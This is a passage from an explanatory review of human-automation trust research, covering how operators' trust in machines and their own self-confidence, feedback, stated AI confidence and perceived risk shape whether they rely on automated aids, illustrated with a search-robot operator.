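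Patton's first experiment was larger than most earlier ones. She recruited 155 students to run a simulated warehouse, where they matched package codes on one half of the screen and watched a truck fill up on the other. They had three seconds to dispatch the truck once it was full. An automatic alert could signal when to dispatch the truck, but it made two errors in every 15 trials. After practising with and without the alert, the students chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice twice, once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

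Students who never turned the alert on trusted it less and were more self-confident than the others. The groups differed most clearly in the gap between these two ratings, which was widest among students who never used the alert, narrower among those who used it once, and narrowest among those who used it both times. The loose reading has good support here, from a reasonably large sample.

The same data don't fit the strict reading. The students turned the alert on in 55% to 60% of cases, even though their self-confidence was on average about one point higher than their trust on a scale from 1 to 10. Perhaps they thought the alert could do no harm, since they still watched the truck and pressed the button themselves. An operator who hands the joystick over to a search robot gives up more control.

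The order in which students did the tasks also affected how often they used the alert in this experiment. Those who first did the task by hand chose the alert more often, even though the gap between trust and self-confidence was the same whichever way they started. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the alert's benefit easier to notice. If so, students were responding to something that neither the trust nor the self-confidence ratings measured.

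Her second experiment gave weaker results. Fifty people recruited online steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of several other ships was hunting or shadowing them. In the last eight trials, they could turn on an automatic aid that highlighted suspicious ships. The gap between trust and self-confidence correlated at 0.27 with how often they did so, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Trust alone correlated almost as strongly, at 0.25. Some people with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid.

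A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variance, far below Lee's figures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Patton correlated one set of ratings from the end of the session with each person's total use, whereas Lee and Moray followed the same people from trial to trial and knew their previous choices. Still, a researcher who has only a new operator's answers to the two questions should expect to predict how often she will use the machine about as well as Patton did.

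Another observation from the plant fits the hypothesis. Balfe and colleagues, reviewing this work before their study of railway signallers, note that operators used automation with low reliability when conditions became too difficult to manage by hand, for example during faults. According to the hypothesis, they kept using it because they trusted themselves even less, whereas if their decision depended only on trust in the automation, they would have stopped.

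### Following advice from an aid they trusted less than themselves

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. They gave 80 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. For each product, students saw a picture of vertical bars whose length gave a clue to whether the product was intact or faulty, then decided whether to pass or reject it. The bar lengths for intact and faulty products overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a cash lottery.

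The students first worked alone for 60 training trials and 60 test trials, then rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. Next they had 80 training trials with an automatic aid, which showed a red or green cue under each picture, and rated their trust in it on a similar scale. Finally they did 200 test trials with the aid. Its cues were right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% for the other half. Wiczorek and Meyer had adjusted the pictures so that an unaided person's accuracy would fall between these two rates. Everyone learned during training whether each answer was right, but only half of each group kept getting this feedback afterwards.

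Wiczorek and Meyer report performance as sensitivity, or *d′*, which measures how well someone tells good products from bad ones whatever their leaning towards one answer. Converted into percentages, on the assumption that people made both kinds of error equally often, the results look roughly like this:

| | Person alone | Aid alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
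| **Better aid** | 81% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| **Worse aid** | 81% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Students rated their self-confidence at 3.48 on average. Those with the worse aid rated their trust in it at 2.53, so they should have ignored it if people take over when they trust themselves more than the machine. They followed it to some extent anyway and did slightly worse than they had alone. Those with the better aid rated their trust in it at 3.35, about level with their self-confidence, although it was clearly better at the job than they were. Without feedback, they gave its cues too little weight and did not do significantly better than they had alone.

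Feedback made students follow both aids more, and it improved their results with the better aid. It did not increase their trust in the aid. Their confidence was higher with feedback, although by then the question covered decisions they had made with the aid's help. Feedback therefore doesn't seem to have changed the students' behaviour by raising their trust relative to their confidence.

Wiczorek and Meyer also looked at individual differences. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied more on its green cues later, with a correlation of 0.31, while confidence had no correlation with following the aid. The comparison favoured trust, however, because some students had a good aid and others a poor one. That difference alone would make both trust and reliance higher in one group than the other, and so produce a correlation. The students rated their confidence before they had used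 either aid, so the aid's quality could not have affected those ratings.

Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results do not support the hypothesis. They suspect that people saw the aid as a teammate and felt they should both take some notice of it and contribute something themselves. They cite research on human advisers in which even experts accepted about a fifth of novices' advice. Patton instead attributes the result to individual differences, which make the hypothesis an imperfect predictor but do not disprove it.

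Neither explanation seems to give enough attention to the kind of choice people faced. In the plant, an operator who wanted manual control of a pump had to give up automatic control of it, whereas the students in Tel Aviv could follow a cue when the bars were hard to judge and ignore it otherwise. Using cues this way can be sensible even when the aid is poor. If the aid's errors were independent of the student's, a student who was right 81% of the time and weighed the 70% aid's cues perfectly would be right about 84% of the time. The students didn't achieve this because of how they used the cues, but using a less accurate aid was not a mistake in itself.

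Tiredness may account for part of the small drop from 81% to 79%. Everyone worked alone first and then did 200 trials with the aid, and no group continued alone for comparison.

The hypothesis therefore more plausibly explains when the search robot's operator takes the joystick than when she accepts the robot's report that a room is empty. Only one of them can steer at a time, but she can look at the thermal image herself, check the robot's assessment, and rely on whichever judgment seems more certain.

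### When the machine gets better or worse

If the gap between trust and self-confidence guides whether people use a machine, that gap should change when the machine's reliability changes. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people automatic recommendations as they judged which colour dominated in an image. Over 300 trials, the recommendations went from 50% to 100% reliable for one group and from 100% to 50% for the other.

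Trust started high in the second group and fell as the machine got worse. It also fell in the first group, even though the machine was getting better. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose as well. Poor early performance apparently does lasting damage to trust. With only two possible answers, a machine that is right half the time is no better than guessing, and people who have seen it do that badly may not trust it more as it improves.

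Gao and Lee suggest that trust sometimes fails to recover because an operator who has taken over from a pump's controller may not find out that it has been repaired. Self-confidence offers another reason. In the orange-juice plant, operators' self-confidence rose markedly when they had to take over during faults in the automation. The repaired controller then has to regain the trust of an operator who is more confident in her own control than before.

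Rittenberg and colleagues also found that reliability influenced trust more when people's self-confidence was higher. This complicates the idea that self-confidence simply offsets trust. A confident person may be more willing to rate the machine lower when it disagrees with her, and may also judge it better if her confidence is justified.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, take this as a sign that confident people may calibrate their trust better. In Lee and See's terms, it is closer to better resolution than to better calibration, because trust can rise and fall with reliability and still be too high or too low throughout.

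Holland and colleagues ran their own experiment online with a similar task, presented as a soil survey, and analysed data from 80 participants who had done clearly better than chance. The images had blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, so they were hard to judge. Participants gave an answer, saw the machine's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Every ten trials, they rated their trust in the machine and their confidence in their own abilities. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the machine's answer.

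Neither trust nor self-confidence changed much as reliability rose or fell. Self-confidence stayed at around 80 out of 100 in both groups. But people tended to switch to the machine's answers more over time if it improved and less if it got worse. The trends were modest, about 10 to 15 percentage points over the whole experiment, and only the difference between them was statistically significant. Still, if the gap between trust and self-confidence determined reliance, the two groups should not have diverged in how often they switched.

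People may have sensed the change in the machine without their ratings showing it. They could also have behaved this way without noticing any change. For example, suppose a person is right about 70% of the images and her errors are unrelated to the machine's. She is wrong in 30% of their disagreements when the machine is 50% reliable, and in 79% when it is 90% reliable. If she feels less sure when she is wrong, and switches to the machine's answer when she feels unsure, she will switch more often with the better machine even if her opinion of it never changes. Her switching would then depend on her confidence in each decision, which a general rating every ten trials could not measure.

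Holland and colleagues suspect that people needed more feedback to judge their own performance. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how such feedback affects ratings of trust and self-confidence when a machine's reliability changes. Wiczorek and Meyer's results suggest that feedback may change people's behavior more than the trust they report.

### Cause, and whether the ratings can be subtracted

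Most of this evidence is correlational, and the order of events sometimes makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Patton asked the warehouse students about trust and self-confidence after each block in which they had chosen whether to use the alert, to avoid prompting them to think about either beforehand. By then they had just spent a block working with or without it, so their choice may have shaped their ratings as much as the other way round.

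In the plant experiments, Lee and Moray controlled when a pump failed, but a faulty pump gives an operator a direct reason to take over as well as a reason to trust it less. To show that self-confidence itself matters, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about their own ability without changing the machine or the task.

Researchers can also easily invoke the hypothesis after the fact. In a mine-detection experiment reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people were less confident in their own detection, and less accurate, with an aid that raised many false alarms than without it. The paper suggests that their drop in confidence may have led them to rely on the aid instead of checking the images properly. But they could equally have lost confidence in their ability to find mines because they had stopped checking the images.

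Trust and self-confidence also affect each other. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with help from an automatic recommendation, and asked them to rate their trust after every trial. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. A wrong recommendation lowered trust slightly more when the person had been right, though this effect was marginal. People seem to judge a machine partly by comparing it with themselves, so when researchers subtract self-confidence from trust, the trust rating may already include some of that comparison. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, by Williams, Yuh and Jain, accordingly models the two as linked.

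Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that trust and self-confidence are measured on the same scale. An operator who gives both a 7 may mean that the robot is good for a robot and that she is average for a firefighter. If she always overrates herself relative to the robot by the same amount, the equation's individual bias term will absorb the difference. The error still matters for the strict reading, which depends on knowing exactly where trust and self-confidence are equal. The ratings would be easier to compare if operators estimated how many of the next 100 stairwells they would get through and how many the robot would. Most of these experiments instead used agreement scales or ratings from "not at all" to "very much".

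Patton considers some of the earlier experiments too small for firm conclusions, and researchers have repeated few of them. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021; a different Lee) repeated Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Muir and Moray had reported that trust depends first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the repeat, however, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*.

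That failure concerns how trust forms and is not direct evidence about whether people compare trust with self-confidence. But the undergraduates in 2021 also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the operators in 1996, on what was meant to be the same task. In Lee and Moray's equation, this difference would appear as a change in individual bias, and a bias measured on operators in the early 1990s may not predict well how people who have grown up with automation behave.

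## What happens when people misjudge their own ability?

The confidence-versus-trust hypothesis describes how people choose, whether or not they choose well. An operator gets the best result by leaving a job to whichever is more likely to do it right, herself or the robot. She can do that reliably only if she judges accurately how likely each is to succeed. Research on trust calibration deals with her judgment of the robot, but misjudging herself can do as much damage.

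Suppose the search robot labels 75 of every 100 thermal images correctly, and three operators know this. Each operator misjudges her own ability by 20 images in 100, and each uses her own answers or the robot's, whichever she thinks are more accurate.

| Operator | Would get right | Thinks she would get right | Uses | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 65 | 85 | Her own answers | 10 |
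| **Bea** | 85 | 65 | The robot's answers | 10 |
| **Carla** | 50 | 70 | The robot's answers | 0 |

Ana's overconfidence leads to disuse, and Bea's underconfidence leads to misuse. Carla is as overconfident as Ana but loses nothing, because even her inflated estimate of her ability is below the robot's 75. Misjudging one's own ability therefore does harm only when it makes a person wrong about whether they or the robot is better, and the loss is then the actual difference in ability between them. As robots improve, more operators will be less able than the robot, like Ana, and fewer will be more able, like Bea, so overconfidence should become the more harmful mistake.

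When a robot only gives advice, the operator can decide whether to follow it on each image, so she also needs to be more confident in her decisions on the images she gets right than on those she gets wrong.

### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate their performance ignore good advice. The researchers analysed answers from 249 people recruited online to multiple-choice questions, each about the logic of a short argument. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers set the advice to be right on four of every six questions. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

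| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final answers that were right** | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| **Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing** | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| **Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong** | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| **Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong** | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated their score would have scored about 67% by copying the AI every time, over 20 points more than they did. He et al. conclude that overestimating their own performance leads people to rely too little on the AI. They link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance. Of the 63 lowest scorers, 46 overestimated their score, compared with 7 of the 63 highest scorers.

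The last row of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. People who are too sure of themselves should keep their right answers as well as their wrong ones, yet the overestimators gave up right answers at least as readily as everyone else.

The way the researchers formed the groups may partly explain this. They subtracted each person's actual score from their estimate, but the actual score depended partly on whether the person took or refused advice. Anyone who refused good advice scored lower and was therefore more likely to be classed as an overestimator, whatever their reason for refusing. The estimate also covered answers given with the AI's help, so it isn't a clean measure of people's confidence in doing the task alone.

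In an older experiment, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer measured confidence by people's self-assessed familiarity with the task, which doesn't depend on their scores. People played a game with recommendations from an assistant called the Dining Guru. According to He and colleagues, those who considered themselves very familiar with the task trusted the assistant more but relied on it less, so anyone judging by a trust questionnaire alone would have expected the opposite effect on reliance.

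*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports an experiment that came closer than either of these experiments to changing only people's self-confidence, though it had no machine adviser. The researchers altered what 28 people saw, which slightly raised their confidence in their decisions but left their accuracy and speed the same. People whose confidence rose more changed their minds less often afterwards, with a correlation of −0.69. The researchers could not control how much each person's confidence rose, so something else about these people might explain the correlation. Still, the result suggests that misplaced confidence can make people stick to their answers even when they are no better at the task.

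### Blaming oneself for the machine's mistakes

People can become underconfident while they work. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, had 100 people solve chess puzzles with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions got better at the twentieth puzzle for some people and worse for others. They found that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, guided whether they accepted its suggestions. They also found that people often blamed themselves for poor results and got into a vicious cycle of relying on a poorly performing AI.

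The order of events in each puzzle helps explain this cycle. According to the dataset that Chong and colleagues published, people chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, chose a final move, received feedback on that final move, and then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Someone who had abandoned a good move for the AI's bad one therefore learned that her final choice was poor, but not that her first had been better. If she concluded that she was bad at chess, she had more reason to take the AI's next suggestion.

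Nearly the opposite happened in the orange-juice plant, where operators became more confident when they had to take over from faulty automation. Those operators saw the results of their own control. In the chess task, people received feedback on a choice that might have been the AI's, and a poor AI could lower their opinion of themselves. Similarly, an operator who approves a robot's bad route and then sees the robot get stuck may be unsure whether to blame the robot or her own judgement.

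The finding that only self-confidence matters may be particular to chess. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, designers' confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI had opposite effects on how likely they were to accept its input. This fits the confidence-versus-trust hypothesis better. The designers also tended to draw wrong conclusions from feedback, which left them with inappropriate levels of confidence in both themselves and the AI.

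All these advisers were simple by the standards of late 2026, and some were partly staged. Newer AI may make different mistakes, but people still have to work out whose fault a bad joint result was. That may become harder when a person and an AI write a plan together and nobody can say exactly who contributed what.

### How a machine partner changes self-confidence

If working with a machine changes people's self-confidence, it is harder to compare that confidence with their trust in the machine. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this change occurs in *As Confidence Aligns*. They asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged about 80%. People working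 alone were right 64% of the time.

Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's when they worked with it. The gap shrank by about 0.4 of a standard deviation and was still about 0.3 smaller than at the start once participants were working alone again. They rated their confidence in each answer before seeing the AI's response to that question, so they weren't simply feeling surer because it agreed with them. The shift happened whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions itself.

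Participants' accuracy did not change. Most of them, 201 of the 270, were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, and moving to 76% would increase that to 12. In the first stage, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. That relationship disappeared when they worked with the AI and did not return afterwards.

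In Li and colleagues' study, 90 people had the AI as an adviser. Those with worse calibration tended to reject correct advice more often (a correlation of 0.34), accept wrong advice less often (−0.23) and be less accurate in their final decisions (−0.22). These modest correlations are what one would expect if overconfidence leads to disuse.

The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in confidence came from the AI. Practice could make people more confident without making them better at predicting. Li and colleagues point out that some very confident participants became less confident, so a general rise can't explain everything. However, people who give unusually high or low ratings often give more ordinary ones the next time anyway.

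People's beliefs about their partner can also matter, even if they never see the partner's confidence. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 people judged which of two groups of moving dots was heading closer to vertical. They chose a group, said whether they were sure, saw a partner's choice, and could then switch. The researchers told them that the partner was another person in some blocks and a machine-learning program in others. Both partners were fictitious and programmed to be equally accurate.

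In a study by Sanchez and colleagues, participants were sure of 59% of their answers when they thought their partner was a machine, compared with 63% when they thought it was a person. Their first answers were about equally accurate in both cases. When they disagreed with the partner, they switched 54% of the time for the supposed machine and 35% for the supposed person. The partner's supposed identity affected confidence and switching separately, so the lower confidence apparently did not cause the extra switching.

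Being less confident did not hurt participants in this task, because the partner was right more often than they were. Their first answers were 76% correct, and switching raised their accuracy to 87% with the supposed machine and 82% with the supposed person. With a less accurate partner, the same readiness to switch would have been misuse. The sample was small, but each person made several hundred decisions.

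*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found that seeing an AI-written plan increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. In two experiments, with 200 and 300 people, participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. When they could choose whether to see the AI's plan, those with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were more likely to ask for it. The increase in confidence was found in the second experiment, where the researchers decided at random who saw the plan.

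That increase did not mean they had checked the advice carefully. Colombatto and colleagues had removed an important step from every AI plan, and people who used the plans gave more detailed answers but often failed to notice the omission. Their confidence may also have been in the plan they had produced with the AI's help. Similarly, an operator who has done well with a capable robot could wrongly expect to do just as well when she has to drive without it.

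In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people became more confident in their own creative ability after seeing work they believed was made by an AI rather than a human peer. They attribute this to social comparison. The same process could lower confidence in a task where people expect machines to excel, such as judging the direction of dots. If so, a robot partner's effect on an operator's self-confidence will depend on what the operator thinks robots are good at, as well as on how the robot performs.

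### Choosing between two slow robots

In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (August 2025), Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues studied decision confidence in a task much closer to the search operator's. People drove simulated robots, and the AI gave advice about the robots but did not steer them.

In each of 100 trials, participants used a keyboard to drive two identical-looking robots, one after the other, through a narrow doorway to a traffic cone. One robot responded to commands 20 to 100 milliseconds more slowly, and participants had to say which was quicker. The gap became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, so that nearly everyone would be right about 70% of the time.

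After choosing a robot and rating their confidence from 1 to 4, participants saw the AI's choice and its confidence on the same scale. They could then change their answer and rate their confidence again. The AI was right 70% of the time for every participant. Nguyen and colleagues took its confidence ratings from 100 earlier participants who had done the task alone. Some participants saw ratings from people whose confidence had separated their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC2 of at least 0.65. Others saw ratings from people who had scored 0.55 or less, hardly better than chance.

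They call the first adviser well calibrated and the second poorly calibrated. Strictly speaking, AUROC2 doesn't measure calibration, so an adviser with a high score could still be far too confident overall.

The researchers recruited 100 people and kept 80. They excluded anyone who was right less than 65% of the time or gave the same confidence rating in more than 95 trials. This removed inattentive participants, but it may also have removed some who tried hard but did badly, and those are the people most likely to overrate themselves.

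| | Adviser with informative confidence | Adviser with uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 42 | 38 |
| **Changes from a wrong answer to a right one** | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| **Changes from a right answer to a wrong one** | 11.0% | 25.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of all changes of mind. With only two robots to choose from, every change is either a correction or a new error, so each column should add up to 100%, but both total about 54%. This could happen if the researchers averaged over participants and counted those who never changed their minds as zero. Whatever the explanation, people made almost four corrections for every new error with the better adviser, and only slightly more corrections than new errors with the worse one.

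Both advisers were right equally often, but they were not equally useful, because only one expressed confidence in a way that helped people work out when to listen. An operator who trusts a robot's overall record may still need to know which of its reports to doubt.

Participants also did worse when their confidence ratings were distributed very differently from the AI's. This relationship accounted for 18% of the variation in the accuracy of their final choices. People and the AI were about equally accurate in the robot task, so similar confidence was often appropriate. In the income task used by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 16 percentage points more often than people were, which may explain why matching the AI's confidence more closely did harm in that study.

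### Accepting the more confident answer

In the robot task, Nguyen and colleagues also tried taking the final choice away from the participant by accepting whichever answer had higher confidence when the person and the AI disagreed. They call this maximum confidence slating, a method researchers had previously used to combine two people's judgements.

Suppose the operator is 70% confident that a grey shape is a person, and the robot is 80% confident that it is a radiator. Under the maximum-confidence rule, the team chooses the radiator. A radiator is indeed more likely if both are well calibrated, used independent evidence and started out considering the two possibilities equally likely. The robot's evidence favours a radiator by 4 to 1, and the operator's favours a person by 7 to 3. Combined, the evidence favours a radiator by about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%.

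Unlike a comparison of trust with self-confidence, the rule ignores the operator's general opinion of the robot. It uses the answer of whichever of them is surer about each image, so it can draw on the strengths of both when they are equally good overall but make mistakes on different images.

When participants and the AI disagreed, the rule produced more correct decisions than participants did when they had the final say. With the better adviser, the rule was correct 64.3% of the time and participants 60.2%, a small advantage of about four correct decisions in every 100. The paper also reports 75.0% accuracy for the rule with this adviser and 70.5% with the worse one, but it does not explain why the 64.3% figure is so much lower than the 75.0% figure. The lower figure may cover only disagreements, which tend to occur on harder trials.

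It also did better than an algorithm that learned from experience whether to favour the person or the AI. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that confidence in the particular case was a better guide than overall performance. This makes sense because the person and the AI had similar records on the task, which gave little reason to prefer either one.

The rule did less well with the adviser whose confidence was uninformative. The researchers paired this adviser's answers with those of all the participants and compared several ways of choosing between them. The rule no longer improved on using the answers of whichever member of the pair was more accurate overall. The paper reports that this member did slightly but significantly better than the rule, but the test statistic (*t* = −1.15) is too small for the difference to be significant.

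The rule can do worse than that if one party is badly overconfident. Suppose the robot is right only 55% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Its evidence then gives odds of only about 1.2 to 1 for a radiator, while the operator's gives 7 to 3 for a person. Together, these give about a 66% probability that the shape is a person, yet the rule still chooses the radiator. An overconfident operator would cause the same problem in reverse.

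An adviser's AUROC2 is therefore not enough to tell whether the rule will work. If a robot's confidence ratings were all too high by the same amount, its AUROC2 would not be affected, but the rule would choose the robot's answers too often. Both parties have to use the scale in the same way, which is hard to check with a four-point scale.

People might also adapt to a rule that settles disagreements by higher confidence. Li and colleagues applied this rule to the 90 people in their study who worked with the AI as an equal partner. In that group, worse calibration was associated with lower team accuracy (a correlation of −0.43). Li and colleagues note that these people may have had a motive to report more confidence so that their answers would be chosen. In a real search, an operator who has noticed that she gets her way when she is surer could unintentionally make the rule useless.

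The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. Sending a team to inspect a radiator wastes time, but mistaking a person for a radiator could leave that person to die. An operator might reasonably send the team even when she thinks the object is probably a radiator and the robot has classified it as one.

### Correcting people's self-confidence

If misjudged ability leads to bad choices, helping people judge it better should improve the results. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in three studies in *Are You Really Sure?*, using the same kind of income prediction task as Li and colleagues. The AI adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 75% of the time.

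The researchers measured how much people misjudged their ability using the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher groups a person's answers by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, giving more weight to larger groups. A perfect score is zero. For example, if someone is 90% confident about ten answers and gets seven right, the difference is 20 percentage points. If she is 60% confident about ten others and gets six right, the difference is zero, so her expected calibration error is 10 points.

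In the first study, with 94 people, those who misjudged their own ability more tended to reject more correct advice (a correlation of 0.40) and accept more wrong advice (0.34). Both measures included some cases in which people had been wrong from the start, so these correlations may partly reflect poor skill at the task.

The second study compared remedies among 241 people who worked without an AI. One group had to say what might count against their answer before they rated their confidence. Another could bet on their answers with coins worth a small amount of real money. A third group had a training session where they saw the right answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy. The last group had no help.

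| Remedy | Calibration | Accuracy when working alone | Experience of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arguing against one's answer** | Better | Higher | More complex and mentally demanding |
| **Betting** | No clear change | Higher | No worse |
| **Feedback on confidence and accuracy** | Better | Higher | No worse |

People who had no help rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than the two groups whose calibration had improved rated theirs. This suggests that self-reports are a poor measure of whether people know their own limits. Training may even make people less sure of their self-knowledge while improving it.

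Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the third study, in which 57 people had the training session before working with the AI and 60 did not. The trained group was better calibrated and more often followed whichever party was more confident. They rejected correct advice less often, and their final decisions were more accurate. But they did not accept wrong advice significantly less often, and when they initially disagreed with the AI, they were no more likely than the untrained group to end up with the right answer.

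Better use of the AI therefore probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The trained group's answers were already 78% correct before they saw the AI's, which was better than the AI's accuracy, and their final accuracy was not significantly higher. The training had given them 20 extra questions with the answers, so they may simply have learned to predict incomes. The improvement doesn't show that correcting self-confidence makes people choose better between themselves and a machine.

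The same doubt applies to a tutorial in the experiment by He and colleagues. After the first six questions, some participants answered four more with feedback on their mistakes, then another six. Among those who had misjudged their score on the first six, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had first overestimated their score, though this change was not reliable, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated it.

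He and colleagues suggest that learning they were better than they thought made the underestimators overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to rely on it. Luck could also explain much of this pattern. Someone who scores unusually well on six questions is more likely to have underestimated her score, and she will probably do less well on the next six with or without a tutorial. Across all participants, the researchers found no reliable difference in accuracy between those who had the tutorial and those who did not. The tutorial did not change trust in the AI either.

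Feedback can still help in other ways. Li and colleagues found that telling people immediately whether they were right reduced the AI's influence on their confidence. In Wiczorek and Meyer's quality-control task, feedback also improved results with the better aid, although people did not report trusting it more. What the feedback covers seems to matter a great deal. The chess players were told only about their final move, but the search operator would learn more if she also found out how her first choice and the robot's would have turned out. She usually can't find this out during a real search, but a trainer could show her using recorded or simulated searches.

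Asking an operator to argue against herself is harder to fit into a rescue. Ma and colleagues recommend it for important decisions that people don't have to make quickly, and they did not test it with an AI adviser. It might also be wrong for someone like Bea, who already doubts herself too much.

Showing the machine's confidence takes less of the operator's time, and some robots can predict and report how well they will do a task. But in the first study by Ma and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence were no more accurate and no better calibrated than those who did not. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. Li, Yang and Lee (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that an AI's stated confidence can hurt joint work when it is too high or too low.

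Even well-calibrated confidence can be misleading in a particular case. Ma and colleagues chose 20 questions for which the AI's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. The AI was right on nine of the ten questions where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low, so it had high confidence in one wrong answer and low confidence in six right ones. In cases like these, people who had received the training made more errors than those who had not, because they were more inclined to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI.

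Results across the field are similarly mixed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found that an intervention improved people's ability to accept good advice and refuse bad advice, five found that it made this ability worse, and six found no clear effect. Many of these interventions were not aimed at self-confidence. Among those that were, feedback has the best evidence of improving both calibration and team results, but researchers would need to give a comparison group the same amount of practice to find out whether better calibration caused the better results.

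## Does perceived risk make people rely less?

People usually rely less on a machine when they perceive more risk. In most experiments that made a task more dangerous, they watched the machine more closely or took over more often. Their trust in the machine fell in some of these experiments but stayed level in others, and in one influential experiment people relied less on a human adviser and apparently more on the machine. These findings conflict partly because researchers have used the word "risk" for different things.

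### What researchers mean by risk

The search robot's operator might call a staircase risky because the robot's tracks slip on dust, which makes the robot more likely to fail. She might also call it risky because of the harm a failure could cause, since someone is lying at the bottom and any fall could kill them, whoever is steering.

Both of these are distinct from the risk of relying on the robot instead of oneself, which is the difference between the harm the operator expects if the robot steers and the harm she expects if she does. If she is as likely as the robot to make it fall, relying on it adds no risk, however frightening the staircase is. The "relational risk" in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) covers only the harm expected if the robot steers.

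Experimenters can change how often a machine fails or how serious the consequences are, but they can't directly set how risky the task feels to participants. Someone who expects to be paid whatever happens, for example, may not feel at risk when told that money is at stake. Researchers can't tell whether they changed perceived risk unless they ask participants how risky the task felt.

### Why higher stakes can favour either choice

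Invented numbers show how these meanings fit together. Suppose the robot has a 0.08 chance of failing on the stairs, and the operator has a 0.05 chance of failing if she steers. Taking over costs 1 unit of time and effort. She does better to override when

*(robot's chance of failure − her own chance of failure) × harm > cost of taking over*

If a failure does 20 units of harm, the left side is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so she should leave the robot alone. If it does 100 units, the left side is 3, so she should take over. The threshold is about 33 units.

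If she instead estimates her own chance of failure at 0.10, the left side is negative. Relying on the robot is then the better choice at any stake, and its advantage grows as the stakes rise.

| Her estimate of her own chance of failure | Harm | Expected loss if she relies | Expected loss if she overrides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 20 | 1.6 | 2 | Rely |
| **0.05** | 100 | 8 | 6 | Override |
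| **0.10** | 20 | 1.6 | 3 | Rely |
| **0.10** | 100 | 8 | 11 | Rely |

The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on self-confidence. This illustration assumes that a person weighs everything up, which a frightened operator may not do. But researchers have built similar models. One, described in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana et al., 2023), compares the value a person expects from automatic control with the value they expect from manual control.

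Conditions that make the task harder can also lead people to rely more on the robot. Suppose heavy rain doubles the robot's chance of failure from 0.08 to 0.16 and triples the operator's from 0.05 to 0.15. Her advantage over the robot shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01. With a harm of 50, she should take over in dry weather but leave the robot in charge in the rain, even though rain makes both of them more likely to fail.

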